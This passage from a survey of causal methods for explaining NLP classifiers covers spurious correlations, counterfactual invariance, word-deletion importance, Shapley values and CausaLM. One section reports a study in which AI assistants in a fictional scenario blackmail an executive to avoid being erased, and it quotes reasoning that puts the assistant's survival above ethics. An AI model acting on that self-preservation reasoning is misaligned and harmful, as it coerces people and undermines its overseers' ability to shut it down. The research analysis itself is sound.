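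Gardner and colleagues are still right that a classifier shouldn't rely on "delicious" alone. A classifier that uses only the adjective gets 90% of sentences right when $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 0.9$, but 50% in a collection where both are 1/2. These frequencies vary between sources of text much more readily than word meanings do. The accuracy of the rule "pizza means positive" falls even further, from 80% to 20%, if $\alpha$ changes from 0.6 to −0.6.

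Eisenstein also notes a difficulty for both views. Many researchers object when a model associates "not" with contradiction but see nothing wrong with associating "delicious" with praise. In the toy language, the label depends on both words, and suitable values of $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ can make either one uninformative, so treating only "not" as suspicious needs a further argument. One he suggests is that each word should ideally be informative about only a few tasks.

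Real words diverge in much the same way. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, studied online comments that people had labeled toxic or not toxic. They estimated each word's effect on that label by adjusting for the rest of the comment:

| Word | Share of comments with the word that people labeled toxic | Estimated effect of the word, in percentage points |
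|---|---|---|
| guys | 58% | 0.1 |
| president | 55% | 0.2 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |

"Hate" and "gay" predict the label about equally well, but the estimated effect of "gay" is almost four times as large. Bansal and Sharma take this as a possible sign of bias in the annotators, who may have reacted to the word itself. If so, the word does cause the label, but a classifier should still ignore it.

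### Counterfactual invariance

Researchers often test a classifier by changing something that ought not to matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of passing such a test. Let $Z$ be the concept that should not matter, and let $T(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

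$$f(T(z)) = f(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

for every text, except perhaps a set of texts with probability zero. This is stricter than an average effect of zero, which "not" has in the balanced version of the toy language although it flips every label.

A person's labels can be invariant in the same sense. In the toy language, they are invariant to the target but not to the linking phrase or the adjective. A good classifier should match the person's labels in both respects. In their survey, Feder and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. Swapping pizza for sushi is an invariance test, and deleting "not" is a sensitivity test. Both kinds are needed because a classifier that always answers "positive" passes every invariance test but fails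 every sensitivity test.

### When the label comes before the text

Eisenstein's annotator reads a sentence and then labels it. In other datasets the label comes first. The workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses were told which kind to produce, so the label caused the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts common language tasks by what existed first when people collected the data. Summaries and grammatical annotations come after the text. The paper treats the sentiment of a review as a cause of the text, because the writer has an opinion and then expresses it. For some tasks, such as question answering, the order depends on the dataset. SQuAD annotators saw a passage and made up questions to fit an answer in it, while Natural Questions started with people's search queries, and annotators then looked for answers.

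If the label came before the text, as a diagnosis comes before a doctor's note, deleting a word from the text can't change the label. Eisenstein observes that one can instead ask how the text would have changed if the label had been different. For the first part of the sentence, $X_1$, this is $P(X_1 \mid do(Y = y))$.

The causal direction also determines how an invariant classifier's scores are distributed, which matters because researchers rarely have counterfactual texts and often must rely on ordinary data. Suppose film reviewers decide on a verdict before writing, and 80% of comedy reviews are positive but only 20% of horror reviews are. A classifier that recovers each verdict perfectly and doesn't use genre will still score comedies higher on average. Its scores have the same distribution for both genres only among reviews with the same verdict. Veitch and colleagues prove that whenever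 the label causes the text, an invariant classifier's scores are independent of $Z$ given the label, written $f(T) \perp Z \mid Y$.

The text can also come first, as when shoppers read product reviews and vote on whether they are helpful, and a classifier predicts the votes. Suppose that books get more favourable reviews than clothes and that book buyers also vote "helpful" more often. The product then confounds sentiment and helpfulness. Suppose also that how clearly a review is written has nothing to do with its sentiment. A classifier that judges only clarity then gives favourable and unfavourable reviews the same average score, as the condition $f(T) \perp Z$ requires. Veitch and colleagues show that invariant classifiers satisfy this condition under confounding of this kind. The earlier condition fails here. Among reviews with helpful votes, the unfavourable ones are more often for clothes,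 whose buyers vote "helpful" less often, so they tend to be clearer and to score higher.

A dataset's selection rules can also create the association. If a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, genre will predict the verdict in the collection. When the text causes the label and selection is the only source of the association, the condition within each label applies again.

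Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty that grows as the distributions of scores for different values of $Z$ move apart. In one experiment, they treated the star rating of a clothing review as a cause of its text, and altered "the" and "a" so that the altered forms correlated with the rating. They then swapped the altered forms in each review. With the penalty for that causal direction, the swap changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the other penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of it also reduced accuracy. In a second experiment, the model predicted from a review whether the product was clothing, and the wrong penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training with no penalty did.

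Neither condition guarantees invariance, because both describe whole distributions. A classifier can satisfy them even if its answers on individual texts change, as long as the changes cancel out. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of ordinary data.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Invariance is the right goal for "pizza" but not for "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two kinds of word with a pair of quantities that Pearl had defined for causes in general. Let $w$ be a word and $c$ the rest of the text. Write $Y_w$ for the label the text would get with $w$ in it, and $Y_{\text{other}}$ for the label it would get with some other word in that place. The probability of necessity is

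$$PN = P\big(Y_{\text{other}} \neq y \mid w \text{ present},\ c,\ Y = y\big).$$

It applies to texts that contain the word and have the label $y$, and gives the chance that they would lose the label if another word took its place. The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P\big(Y_w = y \mid w \text{ absent},\ c,\ Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label would gain the label if someone added the word. This probability and the probability of necessity both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average over contexts to describe a word as a whole.

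"Titanic" may occur mostly in positive reviews because people like famous films, but inserting it or replacing it with another title almost never changes the sentiment, so its necessity and sufficiency are both near zero. An exception is a sentence like "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the choice of title can change the sentiment. The word "not" has high necessity. If one sentence says that a sum grows over time and the next says that it "will not grow", they contradict each other, but a reader who can't see the "not" can't tell whether they do. "The movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency, since adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive.

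Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - PS$. They concede that this makes nearly everything in language somewhat spurious, because context can change the effect of almost any word. Their view is close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but they draw a different conclusion, which is that a model should ignore a word with low necessity and use a word with high necessity together with the context.

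To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace a feature in 20 examples and then labeled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences of an inference pair, and 0 for punctuation. They did not estimate sufficiency, and whether "not" is sufficient is less clear than they suggest. In Eisenstein's one-clause sentences, adding "not" to a positive sentence always makes it negative, so by their definition it is fully sufficient for the negative label. It becomes insufficient in longer texts, where it may negate something unimportant.

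Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, later used the same pair of quantities to retrain the last layer of a classifier, and reported better results than comparable methods on most of four tasks. They switch off one number in the model's representation at a time and measure how the model's own output changes. This measures what is necessary for the model's prediction, so a shortcut the model has learned will count as necessary.

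### Does it help to make a model ignore a feature?

Joshi and colleagues compared a feature of each kind on the inference dataset MNLI. For the unnecessary feature, they added "!!" to the ends of hypotheses. The necessary feature was word overlap, or how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Models tend to predict entailment when overlap is high.

They first balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label. Then they trained RoBERTa on examples with a feature and tested it on examples without it, and the reverse. For "!!", accuracy was about the same on both groups. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge: for a high-overlap pair it may be enough to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean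 the same, while for a low-overlap pair the model may have to know that northern Canada is cold.

Next they tried to remove each feature from the model's representation. Removing "!!" barely changed accuracy, but removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs where overlap is misleading, because the model needs to combine overlap with other information.

They also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the representation, where a higher score means easier. Training on balanced data lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed the score for overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. Two other methods, which give less weight to examples that the shortcut already solves, left "!!" at 42.9 and 48.5. So a feature can remain in the representation even when it is irrelevant and the training method discourages its use.

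An artificial task shows why a necessary feature persists in a model's representation. The input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 occurs somewhere, but not both. "Not" and "delicious" follow the same structure in the balanced toy language. Even when the presence of a 2 was independent of the label, it remained easy to read from the model's representation, because the task cannot be solved without it.

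Necessary features also make tests harder to interpret. Testing whether a model treats overlap as sufficient for entailment requires high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, and these pairs differ from entailments in some other way. RoBERTa labeled 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from MNLI but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built for this purpose. The older BERT labeled 82.5% and 12.9% correctly. The HANS pairs often depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the failures may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

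Balancing can fail even for an irrelevant feature if the causal graph is unsuitable for balancing. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, added irrelevant cues to images of digits and to product reviews. They balanced the data so that the cue no longer predicted the label, trained models, and tested them on data without the unwanted correlations. The worst group is the combination of label and cue with the lowest accuracy.

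| How the data arise | Accuracy on the balanced training mix | Accuracy with the correlations gone | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit causes the image, one colour cue | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| The review causes the helpfulness vote, altered words as cue | 57% | 58% | 40% |
| The digit causes the image, a second cue left unbalanced | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| The digit causes the image, colour depends on both digit and cue | 90% | 67% | 0% |

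Balancing worked very well in the first case, where the worst group's accuracy had been 38% without it. For the reviews, it made accuracy more even but low. A model trained on reviews with equal numbers of each label, but with the cue still correlated with the label, had reached 66% on data with the same mix as its training set. Balancing selects reviews partly by their votes, which are an effect of the text, so it can create a new association between the cue and the quality of the writing.

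As a compromise, Bansal and Sharma propose training the classifier so that a word's effect on its output equals the word's estimated effect on the label. Their main example is a film review that includes a rating such as "8/10". A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 89.0% of such reviews right, but only 5.8% of the negative reviews with a high rating. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of label and rating was 56.3%. Deleting the ratings raised that average to 76.8% but cut overall accuracy to 78.7%. Matching the estimated effect gave 89.4% overall and an average of 63.4%. Aiming for an effect of zero with the same training method gave 89.3% and 68.0%, so using the estimate did not help on these reviews. On two sets of toxic comments, matching the estimated effect did slightly better than aiming for zero on both measures.

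Current language models write open-ended answers, so in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask that answers to two versions of a prompt agree in their advice, assumptions and tone, even if their wording differs. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender or race mentioned, and labeled each pair by whether the difference should matter. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on pairs where it should not. Ordinary training for helpfulness improved the answers but made them less consistent within pairs. One reason is that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

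Four modified training methods reduced the problem, but none fully restored the model's original consistency. The best one compared both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". Another method pushed the model towards the same next word under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's group.

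### What the graph leaves open

All these results depend on knowing the causal graph, and for most corpora nobody recorded it. In the toy language, sentiment labels are an effect of the text. Jin and colleagues treat review sentiment as a cause of the text. For the film reviews with ratings, Bansal and Sharma assume that the label follows from the text, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If the label records the reviewer's own verdict, "8/10" is another expression of that verdict, and deleting the rating from the text could not change the label.

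The data may contain evidence of whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text. Jin and colleagues assume that the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into its effect carry no information about each other. If so, extra unlabeled texts should help a model only when the text is the effect. In published results, such texts improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 cases where the text was the cause and by 1.70 points in 50 cases where the label was. But the standard deviations were 4.23 and 2.05, too large to classify any single dataset this way, and the two groups consist of different tasks.

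Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to determine whether the text or the rating came first in individual reviews. They used a finding from psychology that people's quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. If a star rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the review's sentences, they inferred that the writer had reasoned from the text to the rating. If it was closer to the average for the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first. By this rule, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. A rule unrelated to the true order could also produce splits near one half, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't ask the reviewers.

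Even a known graph describes only the data, not what a model learned from it. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same MNLI examples, yet RoBERTa did far better than BERT on the HANS pairs that are not entailments. In the toy language with $\alpha = 1$, every sentence about pizza is positive and every sentence about sushi is negative, so a classifier that uses only the target makes no mistakes on the corpus. To detect this reliance on the target, someone has to write a sentence that the corpus lacks, such as "The pizza isn't delicious".

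## Deleting, masking and replacing single words

Removing a word from a text in a corpus is the easiest way to make a text that the corpus lacks. A researcher runs a model on the full text, removes one word, runs the model again and compares the two scores. Repeating this for each word gives every word an importance score, which many tools display by colouring the words. The researcher makes the change and keeps the rest of the text the same, so confounding can't explain a difference between the two scores. But the result depends heavily on what the researcher leaves in the word's place.

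### Leaving one word out

Write $f(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives to label $y$ for text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ for the text without its $i$-th word. The leave-one-out importance of that word is

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $y$ is the label that the model itself chose for the full text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define importance this way. An earlier version, by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, uses the label that a person assigned. It takes the loss $S = -\log P(\text{correct label})$ and measures its relative growth when the word $w$ disappears, averaged over the set $E$ of texts that contain the word:

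$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S_{-w}(e) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the scores it reports follow this one.)

Li and colleagues tested three neural networks that graded sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate network and 3.3 in the least accurate. They conclude that the more accurate network is more sensitive to sentiment words, but part of the gap may come from the formula. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 100. An equally large fall from 0.70 to 0.06 scores only about 7 because the initial loss was larger. A more confident network can therefore get higher scores without larger changes in its probabilities.

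Negative scores help find mistakes because they mark words that the model does better without. People had labeled the sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" positive, and removing "skip" cut the loss by 83%. Reviewers usually use "skip" to advise against a film, and the network apparently treated it as negative here too, although the sentence recommends the film.

Deleting one word at a time can miss a word's influence when another word has the same effect on the score. The classifier for restaurant reviews gives 0.9 to any review with a word of praise and 0.1 to the rest. If a review calls the noodles superb and the dumplings delicious, deleting either adjective leaves the score at 0.9, so both get an importance of zero, even though deleting both lowers the score by 0.8. To handle such cases, Li and colleagues trained a second program to search for the smallest set of words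 whose removal changes the model's prediction. Shapley values, which average the change in score from adding a word over every possible order of adding the words, would give each adjective 0.4.

### What goes in the gap

Researchers have several ways of taking a word out:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, with the gap closed |
| Mask token | A special symbol that stood for hidden words when BERT and similar models learned to predict words |
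| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the word blocked so that it can't influence how the network processes the others |
| Averaging over replacements | Many complete texts, each with a different plausible word in the gap |

The choice can matter even for a comma. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that assigned a probability of 0.979 to the positive label for "It's also, clearly, great fun". When they replaced the second comma with a padding symbol, the probability fell to 0.890. This cut the odds of a positive label by a factor of almost 6, although the comma expresses no sentiment.

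Kim and colleagues replace the word with each plausible alternative instead, and average the results:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

The classifier supplies the first factor, and BERT supplies the second, the probability that the word $w$ would occur in the gap. The example still scores 0.977 when "a" replaces the comma. It scores 0.457 with "not", but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so that score has little influence on the average. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, and Kim and colleagues save time by skipping those with a probability of 0.00001 or less.

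They measure importance as the drop in log-odds. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol. In a second test, they replaced the highest-ranked words with words drawn from BERT, and the prediction weakened faster with their ranking than with the others. The second test is weaker evidence because it takes its replacement words from the same model as the method.

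Averaging over likely replacements can give a word low importance because it is easy to guess from its context, even if the model relies on it. In "The noodles were absolutely delicious", the words most likely to replace "delicious" are other words of praise, so the average score would hardly change even if the classifier relied on that adjective alone.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

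The main objection to these tests is that a text with a missing word is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may reflect the damage to the text rather than the loss of that particular word. Feng and colleagues showed how strange the outputs can become by repeatedly removing the least important word from an input and recomputing the scores, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. To save computation, they estimated the importance scores from the network's gradients, which in their experiments picked out the same words as actual deletion.

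One of their tasks was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question about a paragraph. They reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, they cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. With the reduced texts, people's accuracy fell from 81% to 32% on the questions and from 76% to 28% on entailment pairs. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced text next to one with words cut at random, people chose each about half the time.

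The importance scores can still be right in such cases. One paragraph described where two football teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model stayed about 90% confident in the right answer. The word's low score was accurate, because the model didn't need the name to answer, though a human reader would. But the scores are unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after one other word was removed.

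Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training rewards a model for being confident about complete texts but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. They therefore trained their models further, rewarding them for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers when the input was one of the fragments. The reduced questions then averaged 5.0 words, and people answered 52% of them correctly. Accuracy on full questions did not fall. Training on randomly cut texts of the same length did not have this benefit.

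Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to deletion tests for a different reason. They accept that replacing a word causes the change in a given model's output. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on the network's random starting weights and on settings that the developer chose. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every importance score would include the model's output for the mask token, which the training examples taught it nothing about.

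To compare ways of removing words, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI and a set of film reviews. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy, assuming that a larger loss means less familiar input. The attention mask and the mask token caused the smallest losses. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT.

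Averaging over plausible replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. They had also left the mask token out of their comparison, because a classifier never sees it while learning its task. But they replace only one word at a time, and they warn that BERT's suggestions get worse as more of the sentence disappears. With 80% of a review missing, the suggested words can easily turn it into a different review, which would lower accuracy even if every sentence were natural.

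As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on texts with missing words. For every training text, they add a copy with 50% to 95% of its words removed and keep the original label. This made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

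The training also changed how important words seemed to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the ones whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing these words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers but by 31.6 points in those trained on text with gaps. They see this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs distort such measurements. However, the comparison is confounded because the training also teaches a model to answer from whatever words remain.

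Feng and colleagues train the model to be unsure when most of a text's words are missing, whereas Hase and colleagues train it to keep the original answer. Either way, the results describe the retrained model, so neither remedy suits someone who wants to know how an existing model works.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model as it is and compare the words that an explanation picks out with random words. They keep the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and remove the rest, then do the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the model's prediction. Random sets do similar damage to the text, so a win rate well above 50% is hard to attribute to damage alone. (A paraphrase that keeps the meaning can serve as another kind of baseline.)

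The researchers tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using explanations based on either attention weights or gradients. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, keeping only the words chosen by the explanation did worse than keeping only random words. Most of these cases involved gradients, which sometimes ranked words like "a" above words like "gorgeous".

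Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing words with ones from other texts instead of deleting them, after filtering out replacements that hint at a label. For Llama-3.2 on inference pairs, the attention-based explanation had a win rate of 86% with deletion but 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, its win rate was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement. They count a win rate above 55% as evidence in an explanation's favour. By that standard, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 comparisons. When both methods give similar win rates, as they did for Qwen on inference pairs (about 77%), the result is easier to trust.

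### Absent words and Shapley values

Shapley values require a score for every subset of the inputs, so the question of how to fill the gaps comes up many times for a single text. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that are present. The interventional version fills in the others with values from the whole dataset, whether or not they fit:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The conditional version uses only cases that match the inputs in $S$:

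$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The average that Kim and colleagues compute is an estimate of the conditional version with one word absent.

The example by Janzing and colleagues, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and two inputs that are always equal, shows how the versions diverge. Each input is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the scores are:

| Inputs present | Interventional | Conditional |
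|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over both orders of adding the inputs, the interventional credits are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, while the conditional credits are 0.25 each.

The interventional credits show which inputs change the output when someone sets them. The conditional credits measure how much each input helps to predict the output. They would be the same if the model used only $x_2$, so they can't show which of the two inputs the model uses. Leave-one-out with conditional averages does even worse here, giving both inputs zero credit because either one can be inferred from the other.

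A drawback of the interventional version is that it uses unnatural inputs. To score $x_2$ alone, it averages the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 1), but (0, 1) never occurs, so the training data don't constrain the model's output for it. Two networks trained from different random starting weights could give different outputs for (0, 1) while agreeing on every input that does occur. By the argument of Hase and colleagues, the credits would then partly reflect chance. But anyone worried that $x_1$ and $x_2$ might differ in future needs to know what this particular network does with (0, 1).

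*True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a simple model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with some of the inputs. This can help a developer who has removed a sensitive attribute, such as race, find out whether the other inputs still carry information about it. Checking the correlations would serve the same purpose.

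Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a person or text from the numbers fed into the program. An intervention on the numbers doesn't change the world, so the only causal fact they need is that the inputs cause the output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position and objects that in reality changing one feature may change others. Suppose a classifier receives the week of the visit as well as the review, but uses only the praise. The week gets no interventional credit, but it does get causal Shapley credit, because festival week leads to better food, which leads to more praise. The method can separate this indirect effect from any direct one, but it requires knowing how the features influence one another.

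### When a deleted idea comes back

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can delete a sentence from this reasoning and see whether the answer changes. But the model then continues writing, and it may restate the deleted idea later. If the answer stays the same, either the idea was unimportant or the model restated it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by resampling in *Thought Branches*. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations begin with a sentence similar in meaning to the original and others with a different one, so the researchers can compare how often each kind leads to a given outcome. For text that a model writes itself, this comparison is close to an experiment, because the model samples each word at random with probabilities that depend only on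 the text so far. Once that text is fixed, no hidden confounder can influence both the next sentence and what follows.

Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a company reads emails and learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 such cases per model and sorted the sentences in the reasoning by type, such as statements about survival, assessments of the situation, and plans.

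With a single round of resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. The researchers then cut the text again wherever the deleted idea reappeared, and counted the rounds until it stayed away. Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. The researchers also compared the original outcomes with the outcomes when the idea never returned. For statements about survival, the two distributions differed only slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Plans had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was a rationalisation and did not drive the blackmail, though they caution that the text may not reflect everything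 inside the model.

The last comparison is less like an experiment than the single round of resampling was, because it keeps only continuations in which an idea never comes up, and whether the idea comes up depends on everything the model writes after the cut. A continuation without any plan for blackmail may have changed direction for some other reason, and would then be unlikely to end in blackmail anyway. Some of the apparent effect of plans could therefore come from conditioning on later text. The result for survival is harder to explain this way, since the outcomes barely changed.

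The same paper gives a clear example of a sentence that predicts an outcome without causing it. A model read résumés and decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was no 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had a larger effect, and for one résumé it raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points.

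Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had produced itself at that point in the text had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This is similar to the problem with unnatural inputs, but here the unnatural text led researchers to underestimate an effect. The model's own sentences may also have been more persuasive because they were more specific to the situation, not just because they were more natural. In mathematics problems, the model ignored 9% of the handwritten insertions and 32% of its own.

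Later work found that single reasoning steps often have little effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one step and kept the rest. The paper attributes the weak results to redundancy, because a model can recover the answer from the other steps, much as the restaurant classifier can do without one of two words of praise. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Later steps leave the probability of the answer unchanged, and stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

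Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, resampled 50 times from every step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They define the advantage of a step as the probability of reaching the model's original answer after the step, minus the probability before it. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its extended reasoning mode, only about 1.8% of steps changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. The wording of a step is a poor guide to its advantage. In one solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the probability from 52% to 94%. They also trained other models to find the influential steps from the text alone. Among the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were influential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% in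 correct ones.

A step with zero advantage may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Resampling from just before a step that works out part of the expression doesn't change the answer, because the model repeats the same calculation, so the step's advantage is zero. Yet if the model had written a wrong value there, the final answer might have been wrong too. Comparing the original step with substantially different ones would measure how necessary it is, but the model almost never writes a different one when the solution is this predictable.

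## Experiments with a planted correlation and a known answer

Researchers can measure a concept's effect on a model directly if they have copies of the texts with the concept edited out. Usually they don't, so they have to estimate the effect from ordinary texts. To check such an estimate, they need a case where they already know the effect. Feder and colleagues built several for CausaLM. They planted a correlation between a concept and a label, trained classifiers on the data, and measured the concept's effect with edited copies of the test texts. Then they tried to recover that effect without the copies, first by comparing texts with and without the concept, and then by retraining the language model to forget the concept.

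### Adjectives and political figures

The running example is a classifier that labels news articles positive or negative. One article, a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump, names several politicians and uses adjectives ranging from "masterful" to "petty". Suppose that articles about Trump mostly get negative scores. The scores alone don't show why. The classifier may have learned to react to his name, which would be a political bias, or it may react only to adjectives, if journalists choose harsher ones when they write about him.

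Let $C = 1$ if an article contains positive adjectives. Feder and colleagues contrast passive observation of $C$ with an external intervention on it. In slightly simplified notation, the two agree when

$$E[f(\phi(X)) \mid do(C = c)] = E[f(\phi(X)) \mid C = c].$$

Feder and colleagues expect the two sides of the equation to be equal if the adjectives and the political figure are not confounded, so that an author could leave out the positive adjectives without producing an article about someone else. The rest of the article then has the same distribution with and without the adjectives. Political commentary breaks this condition, because a liberal columnist writing about a conservative politician will choose adjectives to match. Feder and colleagues say that the two sides are rarely equal.

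### The planted correlations

For the adjective experiment, the researchers combined 10,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films, half of them positive. A typical review has about one adjective for every seven other words. The "balanced" version contains all the reviews. For the "gentle" version, the researchers dropped the half of the negative reviews with the highest ratios of adjectives to other words, so that a high ratio became a sign of a positive review. For the "aggressive" version, they also dropped the half of the positive reviews with the lowest ratios. The test reviews have the same correlation as the training reviews. To measure the reference effect, the researchers used a program to delete every adjective from each test review, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table".

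For gender and race, they expanded an existing set of template sentences to 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. A typical sentence names a person and describes a mood, such as anger or joy, which the classifier has to predict. To keep the classifier from just memorising which emotion word goes with which mood, they included emotion words that fit several moods and added filler sentences, some of which occur more often with one mood than with others. In the balanced version they picked names at random, and in the other two they picked them so that gender or race correlated with the mood.

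The reference effect for gender comes from replacing "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he" in "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". For race, the edit replaces "Sara" with "Nia", a name from a list of African-American names. These edits replace one value of the concept with another, whereas the edit for adjectives removes the concept.

### A second BERT that forgets the concept

CausaLM estimates the effect from the unedited texts alone. It starts with a copy of BERT and continues its training with an altered objective:

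$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{treated}}$$

The terms $L_{\text{words}}$ and $L_{\text{next}}$ are the errors on BERT's original tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The other two terms come from small classifiers that take BERT's representation as input. One predicts the treated concept, whose effect the researchers want to know. The other predicts a control concept, which they want to preserve because it tends to occur with the treated one.

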